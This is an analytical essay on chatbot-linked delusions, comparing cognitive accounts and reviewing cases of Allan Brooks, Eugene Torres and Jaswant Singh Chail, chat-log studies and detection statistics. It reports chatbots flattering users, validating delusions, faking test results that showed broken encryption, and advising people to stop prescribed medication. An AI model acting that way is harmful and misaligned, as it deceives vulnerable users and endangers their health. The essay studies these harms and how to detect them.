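The accounts differ most over people with no earlier vulnerability. In its original form, the two-factor account implies that an agreeable chatbot shouldn't be enough to give such people a delusion. Even if the chatbot keeps repeating the idea, they should eventually reject it because their belief evaluation is intact. People who do develop a delusion should already have had some weakness that also affects how they evaluate ideas unrelated to the chatbot. Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Delusion* says that delusions about a single topic can arise in otherwise healthy people, but these people could still have a specific weakness that nobody had noticed.

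On the predictive-processing account, anyone who gives a chatbot's agreement too much precision will end up with a belief that is too firm, even without a weakness of that kind. The effect should grow gradually with the number of replies and with how reliable the chatbot seems, and vulnerable people would develop such beliefs sooner. The perfectly rational but trusting user in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* is an extreme example. Her false certainty wouldn't be a delusion, though, because enough contrary evidence would still change her mind.

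Augustin and colleagues draw a related distinction, taken from Flathers and colleagues. A chatbot is an "amplifier" when it worsens existing symptoms and a "catalyst" when new ones appear in someone previously healthy. They think theories of schizophrenia are of limited use for the second group, and that conspiracy beliefs and cults are better comparisons. The alien abduction example suggests a two-factor explanation for that group too, in which the second factor is a belief the person already had. Someone who is sure that AI systems know hidden truths would have less reason to reject a startling claim from one. But if such a belief counts as a second factor, the two accounts become hard to tell apart, because on the predictive-processing account the same person would be giving the chatbot too much precision.

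The accounts also differ on what happens when someone stops using the chatbot. On the two-factor account, if the chatbot's replies were the first factor, stopping should remove what kept suggesting the idea, and even a weakened belief evaluation might then reject it. In the predictive-processing formula, a belief with a precision of 5 keeps that precision when the replies stop, and only contrary evidence will shift it. Morrin and colleagues say that a short break may weaken conviction in some cases, while in others the delusion persists, which they think may point to an underlying vulnerability to psychosis. Those observations could fit either account, especially as people who stop using a chatbot may also start sleeping properly and talking to their families.

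Experiments could better distinguish the two accounts. Researchers could first test how well people evaluate odd claims on unrelated subjects, then give everyone the same agreeable replies from chatbots that differ only in warmth or memory. They could then present evidence against the belief and measure how much each person's belief changed. If the predictive-processing account is right, people with the warmer chatbot should change their beliefs less, even if they did well on the first test. The two-factor account implies that the people who resist the evidence should mostly be those who did badly on that test. Morrin and colleagues propose part of this design, including deliberately contradicting a belief to test how flexible it is. For ethical reasons, such experiments would have to use mild beliefs and stop well short of anything like a delusion.

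Very little research on AI psychosis exists yet. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* found seven articles. Six were conceptual, and the seventh tested how chatbots replied to simulated users, so none measured how a real user's belief formed.

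## What reported cases and chat logs show

Journalists, psychiatrists and a judge have reconstructed how particular users came to hold false beliefs, often from their chat logs. Nobody seems to have tested whether these users remembered who had said what, so any evidence of source confusion has to come from their own remarks. It is easier to spot users treating a chatbot's agreement as stronger evidence than it was, because transcripts show when they asked for confirmation and how they used the answer.

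### A mathematical discovery

Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter near Toronto, gave New York Times reporters his whole ChatGPT history. DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens* reprints their article. One afternoon in May 2025, after his son had shown him a video about pi, Brooks asked ChatGPT to explain the number. When the conversation moved on to physics, he remarked that current ways of modelling the world seemed like a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional universe. ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful". It later called his vague idea about time and numbers revolutionary. Brooks had not finished high school and was sceptical. Eight hours after his first question, he asked whether he sounded delusional, and ChatGPT said he was "not even remotely crazy".

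According to Futurism, Brooks and ChatGPT chose the name "chronoarithmics" for the theory together. ChatGPT said the theory could help with code-breaking, ran what it called simulations, and reported that it had cracked the encryption that protects online payments. Its programs had made little progress, and it had faked the success. It told Brooks to warn people and drafted the messages he sent to security specialists and government agencies. Only a mathematician at an American agency answered, asking for proof. ChatGPT told Brooks that the others were silent because his findings were so serious.

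Brooks asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times in three weeks, and it reassured him each time. Using the earlier likelihood ratio of 1.125 for a chatbot that nearly always agrees, someone who treated 50 such answers as independent would multiply the odds by 1.125^50, or about 360. But ChatGPT's answers to Brooks all drew on the same history, so the later ones added very little evidence.

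Besides overcounting agreement, Brooks believed a false report of a test in which a program broke standard encryption. A real break would have been excellent evidence for the theory, but he didn't have the expertise to check the report. When he sent his best friend a screenshot, the friend replied that Brooks might be onto something. The friend was judging what ChatGPT had written, so his opinion wasn't independent confirmation.

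Brooks showed little sign of forgetting whose idea it was. He told the reporters that he and ChatGPT had developed a framework "based on my ideas". That may overstate his contribution, since he wrote about 90,000 words and ChatGPT wrote more than a million. He may remember some of ChatGPT's additions as his own, as people do with ideas they have worked to improve, but we can't tell from an interview.

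Michigan Public (2026) reports that he began to doubt his discovery when the experts he had written to didn't respond. He asked ChatGPT whether it might all be a hallucination, and it firmly replied that the work was sound. He then described the discovery to Google's Gemini, which estimated the chance that it was true at close to 0%. After a long argument, ChatGPT reversed its answer and said that none of it was real.

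When the reporters gave Gemini and Claude short excerpts from the middle of the conversation and asked each to write the next reply, both responded much as ChatGPT had. This suggests that Brooks did not simply need a better chatbot. Gemini helped him because he gave it the finished story in his first message. Even then it had only his description to go on, and it might have told someone with a real breakthrough much the same. It gave him a sensible estimate of how likely such a discovery was in the first place, which 50 rounds of reassurance had made him lose sight of.

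Clinicians disagree about whether Brooks was ill. A psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of the chat saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features, and thought Brooks's cannabis use was significant. The therapist Brooks began seeing in July did not think he had been psychotic or clinically delusional. Brooks abandoned the belief within weeks when he saw evidence against it, which doesn't fit the definition of a delusion well. But he had been skipping meals and sleep, and a short manic episode might have been ending anyway.

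### A simulated reality

Eugene Torres, an accountant in Manhattan, had used ChatGPT for spreadsheets and legal advice. In May 2025 he began discussing with it the theory that we live in a computer simulation, according to The Star's *They asked an AI chatbot questions. The answers sent them spiraling* (2025), which carries the opening of another New York Times article. A forum post headed *AI* quotes ChatGPT as replying that he had touched on "many people's private, unshakable intuitions" that something about reality feels off. The reply made his idea sound like something many people had noticed independently. Many people may have that feeling, but it would be only weak evidence that reality is staged.

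ChatGPT soon went well beyond the theory and told Torres that he was one of the "Breakers", souls placed in false systems to wake them from within (Ha, 2025, *Spiraling with ChatGPT*). For about a week, Torres believed that he was trapped in a false universe. According to the Times's account, quoted in Longreads (2025), ChatGPT instructed him to stop taking his sleeping pills and an anti-anxiety medicine and to take more ketamine, an anaesthetic that can make people feel detached from reality. He did so, and cut ties with friends and family. He and his mother said he had no history of mental illness that might explain the episode.

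Torres thought of ChatGPT as a search engine with access to a vast library and didn't know that it tended to agree with its users. Someone who sees a chatbot that way can remember that he raised the subject and still take the reply for something the chatbot had looked up, which is overcounted agreement. The claim about Breakers, however, seems to have come from ChatGPT, so when Torres accepted it he was trusting an unreliable source about something new, rather than mistaking his own belief for outside support.

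Gruber (2025), a technology writer, objected that the Times had plenty of evidence that ChatGPT fed Torres's delusions but none that it caused them. This is a fair reading of the reported events. Torres was already taking ketamine, and the changes to his medicines could have made him worse whatever he believed about simulations. But if he made those changes because ChatGPT told him to, it contributed to the harm in a way unrelated to confirming his beliefs.

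### A plan older than the chatbot

On Christmas Day 2021, police arrested Jaswant Singh Chail, then 19, who had a loaded crossbow in the private grounds of Windsor Castle. He said he was there to kill the Queen. He had spent much of that month talking to "Sarai", a companion he had created on the chatbot app Replika. He later pleaded guilty to three offences. The judge set out these events when sentencing him (*R v Chail*, Hilliard, 2023).

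| When, in 2021 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Early in the year | Chail forms a plan to kill the Queen, mainly to avenge the 1919 Amritsar massacre, and applies for military and police jobs, some of them to get closer to the royal family |
| September | He searches online for the royal family's Christmas plans; the judge thought he might have become psychotic by now, but not earlier |
| 9 November | He buys the crossbow |
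| 2 December | He joins Replika and creates Sarai |
| 5 December | He tells Sarai that he is an assassin and asks if it still loves him |
| 11 December | Sarai says that his purpose is to live |
| 13 December | He asks if he is mad or delusional, and Sarai says it doesn't think so |
| 22 December | He asks whether he could act earlier than planned, and Sarai reassures him |
| 25 December | He climbs into the castle grounds and gives himself up to a police officer |

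Chail had the plan months before he joined the app, so Sarai can't have given it to him. The judge also found that the plan was not a product of his illness, which had "attached itself to his pre-existing preoccupations". Sarai encouraged him, but Chail told police that he surrendered because he remembered Sarai telling him that his purpose was to live. The judge accepted that this was why he abandoned the attack.

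The three psychiatrists who gave evidence disagreed about his state of mind. Two thought he had been psychotic. The third thought that he knew his visions were unreal and could control them, but that Sarai's supportive replies may have strengthened his intentions. The judge sided with the two who had treated him.

Chail's is the only one of the three cases with clear signs of confusion about sources, and the confusion is of an unusual kind. He had heard a female voice since childhood, and after his arrest he told doctors that the voice and the app were the same person. Yet in his journal he had compared what "a confident sounding voice" told him about the Queen's whereabouts with what Sarai had said, as if they were two informants. He doesn't seem to have lost track of whose plan it was, since he told a psychiatrist that the figures he saw and heard, including Sarai, had encouraged him but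 had never told him to kill the Queen.

In *Hallucinating with AI*, the philosopher Osler (2025) uses the case to argue that a delusion can be spread across a person and a chatbot. The argument starts from the theory of distributed cognition, according to which thinking can include things outside the head. In the standard example, Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease, writes addresses in a notebook and consults it as other people consult their memories, so the notebook is arguably part of his memory. The more someone uses such a tool, trusts it and adapts it to themselves, the more closely it belongs to their thinking. Chail always had Sarai to hand, and used it to record and think through his plans.

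Chail also asked Sarai whether it still loved him, which people don't ask a notebook. Osler argues that Sarai was also a "quasi-Other", which Chail treated as a companion with its own view of him, even at moments when he knew it was a program. People constantly check with each other what is real, as when someone hears a ringing noise and asks their partner if they hear it too. A chatbot can seem to provide that check while taking the user's account as its starting point. Osler suggests that the written record may have added to the effect, because Chail could see in writing that someone else agreed.

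The two roles conflict when a user treats a reply as evidence. If Otto's notebook is part of his memory, finding an address there can't corroborate his memory of it. Similarly, to the extent that a chatbot is part of how Ruth thinks about her headaches, its agreement isn't independent support for her ideas. She can use it as a notebook or consult it as a witness, but she can't count the same reply as both. Osler's account also makes source confusion harder to define. When an idea develops over hundreds of exchanges, there may be no fact about whether the user or the chatbot came up with it, but it is still possible to ask whether anyone checked it.

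Osler also speculates that Sarai may have helped turn belief into action, since many people with delusions never act on them. The timing weakens this suggestion, because Chail bought his crossbow before Sarai existed. He had also looked for a gun on the dark web.

### What psychiatrists have reported

Few clinical cases have been published, but unlike most news stories, they include a doctor's examination from the time. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* describes a man in his thirties with no psychiatric history. He had taken a large dose of magic mushrooms, along with ketamine, cocaine and alcohol, and then slept about five hours in six nights. He believed that his brain had been rewired and perfected, and that scientists should study its link with AI. He gave his doctors, Shah and Morrin, the transcript of a long conversation with ChatGPT.

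Two of ChatGPT's replies show how a chatbot can seem to check a belief without checking anything. When he asked what mania was, it said that people with mania usually lose insight, whereas he was "checking in, wanting care". It treated his question as a sign that he was well, so he could expect more reassurance each time he asked. When he asked whether its answers were correct, it said they were correct for his situation, "based on what you've told me" and on neuroscience, among other things. Much of this evidence was his own account, which he was in no state to notice.

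ChatGPT gave him some sensible advice, such as to sleep and not to leave his job without a plan. But it also discouraged him from taking olanzapine, the antipsychotic the hospital had prescribed, and he refused it at first, citing the chatbot's advice. His doctors later restricted his access to chatbots, and he improved over two weeks. During that time he also stopped taking drugs, slept, and started olanzapine, so nobody can say how much the restriction helped. Shah and Morrin think the drugs he took beforehand were the more likely cause of the episode.

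The chatbot's role differed in two earlier case reports. In one, a patient became psychotic after taking bromide, reportedly at a chatbot's suggestion. The bromide could explain the psychosis without any change in what the patient believed. In the other, a medical professional with depression, anxiety and ADHD came to believe she was in contact with a dead relative through ChatGPT.

Larger collections of cases exist, but they contain less detail about each person. In Denmark, Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard (2026) reviewed case notes from a large psychiatric service for signs that chatbot use had harmed patients. Such notes can show that staff suspected a link, but not how common the harm is, because staff record chatbot use only if it comes up. They also can't show whether chatbots make healthy people ill, because everyone in the records was already a patient.

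Morrin and colleagues' 2026 review in The Lancet Psychiatry examines how users and chatbots might create delusions together. Shah and Morrin cite it when describing the usual pattern, which is delusions and poor sleep without hallucinations. Their own patient fitted this pattern, but Chail did not.

Tong and colleagues sorted cases that Morrin and colleagues had collected from public reports into four themes: a special mission, a conscious or godlike AI, a love affair with the chatbot, and persecution. They also list four possible explanations for such a report: a psychotic illness that merely took its subject matter from AI, a psychosis set off by stress connected with AI, a mood disorder with delusions about AI, or a strong conviction that falls short of psychosis. They say existing reports aren't enough to reliably distinguish between these.

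### A delusion shared with a chatbot

In *folie à deux*, a rare psychiatric condition, two people share a delusion and reinforce it in each other. Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026), in *Technological folie à deux*, propose that something similar can happen between a person and a chatbot. The user states a suspicion and the chatbot supports it. The user then restates it with more confidence, which influences the chatbot's next reply. Two of the authors are psychiatrists who say they have seen such patterns in patients with emerging psychosis or mania.

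The comparison is imperfect because, when two people share a delusion, the one who adopts it often has less authority than the one who passes it on. With a chatbot, the user supplies the belief and then hears it repeated by what appears to be the greater authority. Dohnány and colleagues also use the phrase "single-person echo chamber", which seems to me the better description because only the user starts with a belief.

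To test whether the loop could work, the researchers had one copy of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini play a user and another play a chatbot in 300 short conversations. The user always began by saying that colleagues hadn't invited them to lunch and wondering whether this was deliberate. The researchers told the simulated users to show different levels of paranoia, and gave the chatbot one of six characters, ranging from one that fed paranoia to one that asked questions. A third copy of the model rated the paranoia in each message from 1 to 10.

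Dohnány and colleagues simulated conversations between two copies of one language model, one playing a worried employee and the other a chatbot. A more paranoid message from either side predicted a more paranoid reply from the other, after allowing for how paranoid each side had already been. The coefficient was 0.374 from chatbot to user and 0.450 from user to chatbot. So the loop can run in both directions, at least in this simulation. But the model playing the employee may be as inclined to go along with what it reads as the one playing the chatbot, so the result may not show how readily people go along with a chatbot. Dohnány and colleagues accept that the simulation provides little evidence about human thinking.

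### Who influenced whom in 19 people's logs

Mehta and colleagues looked for the same loop in real conversations, using the chat logs of 19 people, which were also the source of the message codes described earlier. An AI system labelled about 390,000 messages by whether they endorsed a delusion, defined as an impossible or highly implausible idea. It flagged 15.3% of the users' messages and 28.6% of the chatbots'.

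The researchers then estimated four kinds of influence: chatbot on user, user on chatbot, and each side on its own later messages. In their model, every delusional message adds to a running total for each path it belongs to, and the total shrinks by a fixed proportion at each turn. In symbols,

new total = e^(−λ) × (old total + new delusional messages),

where λ sets how fast the influence fades. A coefficient, β, then converts the total into a change in the log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) that the next message will be delusional.

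The first two columns of figures below are the researchers' estimates, and the last two are calculated from them. The third shows the factor by which the odds of a delusional message rise because of one delusional message just before it, and the fourth shows the average rise across the conversations.

| Influence | Coefficient (β) | Half-life in turns | Effect of one message on the next | Average effect |
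|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | × 1.7 | × 1.5 |
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | × 3.5 | × 1.3 |
| User on self | 1.01 | 2.40 | × 2.1 | × 1.5 |
| Chatbot on itself | 1.25 | 2.52 | × 2.6 | × 3.0 |

The user's influence has by far the largest coefficient, 5.68, but it fades quickly, while the chatbot's influence on itself builds up. By these estimates, a typical chatbot in the sample would endorse a delusion about 7% of the time if there were no earlier delusional messages. After a long unbroken run of its own delusional replies, that would rise to about 80%, even if the user had stopped saying anything delusional. For a typical user, with no delusional messages from the chatbot, the equivalent figure would rise from about 5% to about 50% after a long unbroken run of the user's own delusional messages.

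This could explain why Brooks's doubts had so little effect. Each doubt was a single message in a conversation where thousands of earlier replies had treated the discovery as real. It also suggests that sycophancy towards the user's latest message is only part of the problem, because a chatbot that never flattered people could still keep a delusion going by staying consistent with its earlier replies.

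Mehta and colleagues tested whether the chatbots affected users at all by comparing the full model with one that left out the chatbot's influence on the user. If chatbots only echo what people already believe, the simpler model should predict users' messages about as well. It did worse, and the difference was far too large to be chance (a likelihood-ratio statistic of 2,988 with three degrees of freedom). But with about 181,000 user messages, even a slight improvement would be statistically significant, so the statistic certainly makes the influence look larger than it was. On average, the full model gave what the user actually wrote a probability less than 1% higher than the simpler model did. That figure may understate the influence at the moments that mattered, because most messages were easy to predict either way.

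### Whether the delusions would have developed anyway

Mehta and colleagues use Granger causality. One series of events "Granger-causes" another if its past helps predict the other's future better than the other's own past does alone. Causes come before their effects, so a cause should help predict its effect in this way. The result therefore rules out a simple version of the view that chatbots only echo their users, in which the replies add no information about what the user will say next.

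The same pattern in a chat log can have other causes. Suppose a man is becoming manic and sleeping less each night. His messages hint at a grand mission, the chatbot spells it out, and he states it himself in his next message. The chatbot's reply came first and predicted what he wrote, but he might have written it anyway.

Labelling errors make this worse. The AI system missed about one in five of the user messages that human raters considered delusional. When it missed a user's message but caught the chatbot's reply, the reply would help predict the user's next message without having influenced it, because it reflected what the user already believed. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that their model ignores labelling errors and that hidden causes could explain part of the pattern.

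The rival explanation is that these people would have become deluded anyway, and chatbots only supplied the subject of their delusions. People with psychosis have long had delusions about the technology of their day, including radio and television, and few psychiatrists would say that radio caused the illness. Some cases must also be coincidence. The Times put ChatGPT's weekly users at 700 million in August 2025. If one in 10,000 of them had a first psychotic episode in a given year for unrelated reasons, that would be 70,000 people, many of whom would have talked to ChatGPT about it.

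Brooks's history shows how hard it is to decide such a case. He is suing OpenAI, and Fortune (2025) reports his claim that ChatGPT was a useful tool for more than two years before it changed without warning and drew him into delusions. The long period without trouble suggests that something changed. The product may have changed, since OpenAI had expanded ChatGPT's memory for past conversations that spring. Alternatively, Brooks may have changed, or just the subject he was discussing, since requests for recipes are unlikely to lead to a grand theory.

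Whether these events would have happened without a chatbot is several questions, which can have different answers for the same person. Chail would still have had his plan, but he might not have believed that he and Sarai would be united after death. Drugs and lack of sleep probably started the episode in Shah and Morrin's patient, but the chatbot may have delayed his treatment. It is hard to see how Brooks's belief would have taken the form it did without ChatGPT, which helped to name the theory, invented the test results and explained away the experts' silence. His case doesn't fit the view that a chatbot only supplies a delusion's subject matter, though he might have become unwell anyway.

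The evidence about cause is also stronger for some parts of the loop than for others. In one experiment, researchers gave several models different amounts of the same conversation's history, and some models gave riskier replies when they had more of it. The later parts of that history were also more extreme, so length alone may not explain the result. Other experiments have shown that agreeable chatbots can make people more certain of their guesses and opinions, at least for a short time. No experiment has shown that a chatbot's agreement can go on to produce a delusion, and it would be unethical to try.

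Researchers could randomly give heavy users a chatbot that is less agreeable, or that doesn't build on its own earlier claims, and see whether fewer of them develop fixed false beliefs. Such a trial would need a very large number of people because the outcome is rare. Companies change their models for everyone every few months, so comparing health records from before and after a change might be a cheaper but less precise method, if doctors had already started asking patients about chatbots.

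## Signals in a conversation that a model could watch for

Doctors rarely see a patient's chat history, but a chatbot usually receives the whole of the current conversation with each new message. It could therefore compare what a user says now with what they said earlier. Different comparisons would help it spot source confusion, overcounted agreement or weakened checking. A chatbot that watched only for signs of psychosis would miss Ruth, who has none.

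### What each problem looks like in a transcript

Source confusion should be the easiest to check, because the transcript shows who said what. Suppose Ruth returns to the same conversation a week later and writes, "since you worked out that it's the ventilation, should I tell my manager?", although she proposed that theory herself in her first message. She might also quote the chatbot's restatement back to it as a finding. Neither remark proves that she has forgotten the theory was hers, since "you worked out" may be a loose way of referring to the conversation.

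A model could watch for users who treat its agreement as independent evidence for their own ideas. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Language models rated the conversations and summarised groups of similar ones. In one group, users claimed to be time travellers or cosmic warriors and treated each validating reply as "independent confirmation of their exceptional status". Some cited other chatbots' answers as further evidence. In another group, people who believed they were being watched kept asking "am I crazy?" and took each reassuring answer as proof.

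Repeated requests for confirmation are an ambiguous signal, though. The same study describes anxious users who kept asking "are you sure?" about their health or relationships, despite getting consistent answers. No answer satisfied them for long, so they weren't giving the answers too much weight. A clearer sign is when the user offers the model's agreement as a reason ("you agree, so it must be true") or uses it to support a bigger claim.

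Signs that a user has become worse at checking their ideas take longer to appear. The user may grow more certain without any new evidence from outside the chat. They may also explain away every objection or stop seeing other people as worth asking. Sharma and colleagues describe users who went from tentative ideas about physics to claims of Nobel-worthy work, and others who dismissed scientific consensus as corruption. Some heavily dependent users had given up on their families and therapists as sources of help.

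Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with signs that they had adopted a false belief, so a satisfied user may still be at risk.

| Signal | Problem it could reveal | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| User credits the chatbot with a claim the user introduced | Source confusion | Proposed only |
| User quotes the chatbot's restatement as a finding | Source confusion | Proposed only |
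| User repeatedly asks for confirmation | Overcounted agreement | Seen in real chats; also common in anxiety |
| User offers the chatbot's agreement as proof | Overcounted agreement | Seen in real chats |
| Certainty rises with no new outside evidence | Weakened checking | Rising certainty seen in real chats; nobody has checked it against the evidence users had |
| User explains away every objection | Weakened checking | Seen in real chats |
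| User drops other people as sources | Weakened checking | Seen in real chats |

Nobody seems to have measured how well any of these signals predicts a lasting false belief. Sharma and colleagues did compare a model's ratings of broader qualities, such as dependence on the chatbot, with a human's. Across 350 ratings of 50 conversations, the model chose the same severity level 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. The researchers warn that their summaries of groups of conversations did not always reflect them accurately.

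### A record of each claim

A chatbot could track several of these signals by keeping a short record of who first made each important claim, how often the chatbot had restated it, and what outside evidence had entered the conversation. After Ruth's first exchange, the record might look like this.

| Claim | Who said it first | Chatbot's restatements | Outside evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The new ventilation is causing the symptoms | Ruth, who was "wondering" | 1, as a pattern she had "noticed" | None |
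| The symptoms began after the system changed | Ruth, who said "around then" | 1, as "after" | None; nobody has checked the dates |
| Badly maintained systems can spread mould | The chatbot | 0 | True of buildings in general; nothing about this one |
| Ruth feels better at weekends | Nobody; the chatbot said that people in this situation often do | 0 | None; Ruth hasn't compared |

If Ruth asks three more times whether the ventilation could be the cause, and the chatbot restates the theory each time, the first count rises to 4 while the last column stays at "None". If the building manager then tells her that the contractors came a month after her first headache, that is the first outside evidence in the record, and it counts against the theory. The chatbot might suggest that the manager meant the final inspection. The record should list that suggestion as a guess and keep the manager's date.

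Counting restatements helps a model notice repetition that new wording can hide. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), a person rating ChatGPT's replies thought at first that their fancy language was reinforcing a delusion, but found on a closer reading that "the content itself was the same thing over and over again".

A claim record would also have limits. It can show who first raised a claim in the conversation, but Ruth may have heard the theory from a colleague the day before, or have evidence she never typed. The model that fills in the record also has to decide whether "this building is making us ill" is the same claim as the one about ventilation. Existing tools don't solve this. The codes in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, for instance, apply to single messages, so they can't show who raised an idea 200 messages earlier.

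Nobody appears to have tested such a record, but it would at least preserve the context that Bensal and colleagues found ordinary memory notes tend to drop. A note saying "Ruth suspects the ventilation; no evidence yet" should be less likely to be treated as fact a month later.

### The DelusionScore study

Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues (2026) tested a different kind of signal in *AI Psychosis*. Their DelusionScore is a running score of how much a user's language resembles writing about delusions and similar experiences.

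To build it, they collected 1,500 posts from Reddit forums such as r/Paranoia, r/HearingVoicesNetwork and r/Depersonalization, and 1,500 from forums such as r/AskPhysics and r/Cooking. A language model converted each post into 384 numbers that represent its meaning. The researchers then used logistic regression, a standard statistical method, to find a weight for each number that best separated the two sets. For a new message,

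score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)),

where z is a constant plus the weighted sum of the 384 numbers. The result lies between 0 and 1, and a high score means that the message resembles posts from the first set of forums. On posts kept back for testing, the classifier found 88% of those from the delusion-related forums, and 94% of the posts it flagged did come from them.

Those figures measure how well it identified the forum, which isn't quite the same as identifying a delusion. Two people judged 100 posts by their content, and their labels matched the forum 80% of the time. On messages from conversations, the score agreed with human judgements 76% of the time.

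To simulate users, the researchers then selected 1,166 people who had each posted at least 100 times in the delusion-related forums, and 18,596 people from the other forums with broadly similar writing and posting habits. They gave a small version of GPT-5 five of a person's old posts and had it write new messages in that style. The simulated users had 34-turn conversations with GPT-5, Llama-8B and Qwen-8B. The resulting dataset contains 3,500 delusion-related conversations.

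In another set of conversations, the researchers added the score of the user's latest message to the chatbot's instructions before each reply and told the chatbot to respond "accordingly". The table shows the results.

| Chatbot | Delusion-related users: average score | Their change per turn | Comparison users: average score | Their change per turn | Delusion-related users' change per turn when the chatbot saw the score |
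|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.75 | +0.021 | 0.37 | −0.013 | −0.019 |
| Llama-8B | 0.72 | +0.018 | 0.38 | −0.014 | −0.019 |
| Qwen-8B | 0.74 | +0.020 | 0.37 | −0.012 | −0.017 |

The published examples have 17 messages from each side. If the slopes are per user message, a rise of 0.021 adds up to about a third of the scale over a conversation. Scores rose fastest, or tied for fastest, when users doubted whether the world was real.

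In one example, a simulated user imagines running a café. The chatbot calls the idea "almost like a calling" and later says it sounds like memory rather than fantasy. The user's score rises from 0.42 to 0.90. When the chatbot has access to the score, it instead says that repetition can make an idea feel more certain than it is, and the score falls to 0.21.

Two people also judged whether delusion-related language was decreasing in 100 conversations, and 88% of the time their answers matched whether the chatbot had seen the score. The method also avoids the expense of retraining. But the researchers don't report a comparison with a fixed warning, so the words "delusion score", rather than the number, could have made the chatbot more cautious.

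The original rise is less certain than it looks in the table. When the researchers repeated the analysis without matching the two groups of users, the rise nearly disappeared for Qwen (+0.004) and did disappear for GPT-5 (−0.001), though it remained for Llama (+0.014). The score also responds to things unrelated to delusions. A comparison user's remark that someone "got himself a fat paycheck" scored 0.45, slightly more than the café user's first message about a life that felt "more real than this one". Because the low-scoring examples came from forums about subjects such as physics and cooking, the score may partly measure how far a message is from practical or technical talk. Shimgekar and colleagues acknowledge that it may reflect topic preferences.

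The simulated users are the study's greatest limitation, because they have no beliefs that could grow stronger. As in the simulation by Dohnány and colleagues, the model playing the user may go along with whatever it reads. The falling scores show that cautious replies lead another model to write calmer text, but a real person might feel insulted and switch to a different chatbot, or might find the idea absurd the next day. The researchers describe the conversations as stress tests and make no clinical claims.

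### How often an alarm would be right

Even a good detector would mostly raise false alarms if it screened all users for something rare. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.07% of users active in a given week show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that was about 560,000 people. Au Yeung and colleagues point out that nobody outside the company has validated the figure, and that it doesn't show how many of these people had delusions connected with AI.

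In a hypothetical population of a million users, 700 show such signs. A detector with 80% sensitivity would flag 80% of those 700, and with 99% specificity it would leave 99% of the other users unflagged.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 700 users with signs | 560 | 140 |
| 999,300 users without signs | 9,993 | 989,307 |

The detector flags 10,553 people, and 560 of them, or 5.3%, have signs. A flag is 80 times as likely for someone with signs as for someone without, but the odds that a person has signs start at about 1 to 1,400, so a flag raises them only to about 1 to 18. For half the flags to be right at the same sensitivity, the specificity would have to be about 99.94%.

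The same problem affects the 0.07% figure. If OpenAI's system wrongly flagged seven users in every 10,000, it would report 0.07% even if nobody had any signs. OpenAI compares the task to testing for a rare disease and says small changes in measurement could change its estimates significantly.

OpenAI doesn't seem to have published a newer rate for psychosis or mania. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) gives none, but it reports that weekly users have risen to more than 900 million. At the old rate, that would be about 630,000 people a week.

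More recently, Sharma and colleagues found severe potential for distorting a user's view of reality in 0.076% of Claude conversations, and signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief in 0.048%. The first figure is close to OpenAI's estimate but doesn't confirm it, because it counts conversations rather than people and mainly describes what the chatbot did, such as confirming a delusion or making up information.

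A second signal could make alarms more accurate. If it were as good as the first and their errors were independent, a second flag would raise the odds that a person has signs from 1 to 18 to about 4.5 to 1, or 82%. But requiring both flags would find only 64% of the people with signs. The errors also probably wouldn't be independent. A novelist's story about surveillance that set off one alarm could easily set off the other, so the second alarm would add less evidence than this calculation assumes.

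These calculations apply to detecting psychosis or mania. Mistakes like Ruth's are probably much more common than either, although nobody knows how common. If a third of people who discussed a theory with a chatbot overcounted its agreement, about 98% of those flagged by a detector with the same sensitivity and specificity would have made that mistake. A false alarm would also do less harm, since reminding someone that the ventilation was their idea is much less intrusive than suggesting they see a psychiatrist.

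### Fiction, religion and unusual ideas

People who write stories with a chatbot say many things they don't believe. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* reports that getting a model to distinguish role-play from sincere statements took many rounds of revision. The researchers then reviewed every message the model had flagged for violent or suicidal thoughts. They accepted 82 of the 133 flagged for violent thoughts and 69 of the 81 flagged for suicidal thoughts.

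A claim record could include whether the user asserts something or only writes it for a character, but users can move from one to the other. The simulated café user asks for a scene from a customer's point of view, which is ordinary fiction, then says the scene "feels less like fiction and more like confirmation". A chatbot should give that sentence more weight than strange events in the story.

Religious belief needs different treatment. Someone who believes God has called them to the priesthood might never have outside evidence for it, and that wouldn't make the belief a delusion. The ICD-11 requires a delusion to be abnormal in the person's culture, partly because of such cases, but a chatbot may know little about that culture. Whether the person still listens to others seems a better guide. Many believers test a calling with their clergy or congregation, while some users in the study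 by Sharma and colleagues relied on the chatbot as their main spiritual guide and described themselves as "above my teachers".

Someone with a sound but unusual idea can also show several of these warning signs. A scientist with a new theory may be increasingly sure of it, have an answer to every objection and find that colleagues aren't interested. People make real discoveries with the help of AI, so a detector can't treat an ambitious claim as a symptom. It could look at whether the person wants a test that might prove them wrong. Running a proof through reliable proof-checking software counts as such a test, unlike asking a chatbot to check it 50 times.

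### Signals spread over many chats

Some signals appear only over weeks. Ruth could ask about the ventilation once in each of ten conversations, and each time it would look like her first question. Sharma and colleagues examined every conversation separately, so they couldn't have seen this pattern. If she used different companies' chatbots and counted each one's answer as another opinion, no single company would see it either.

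Chatbots can already carry some warnings from one conversation to another. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier signs of serious risk. ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. They cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others, but not delusions. In the company's own tests, the notes scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contained mistakes. A user could find it hard to correct a mistaken note about a delusion, because the chatbot might treat the user's denials as further evidence of delusion.

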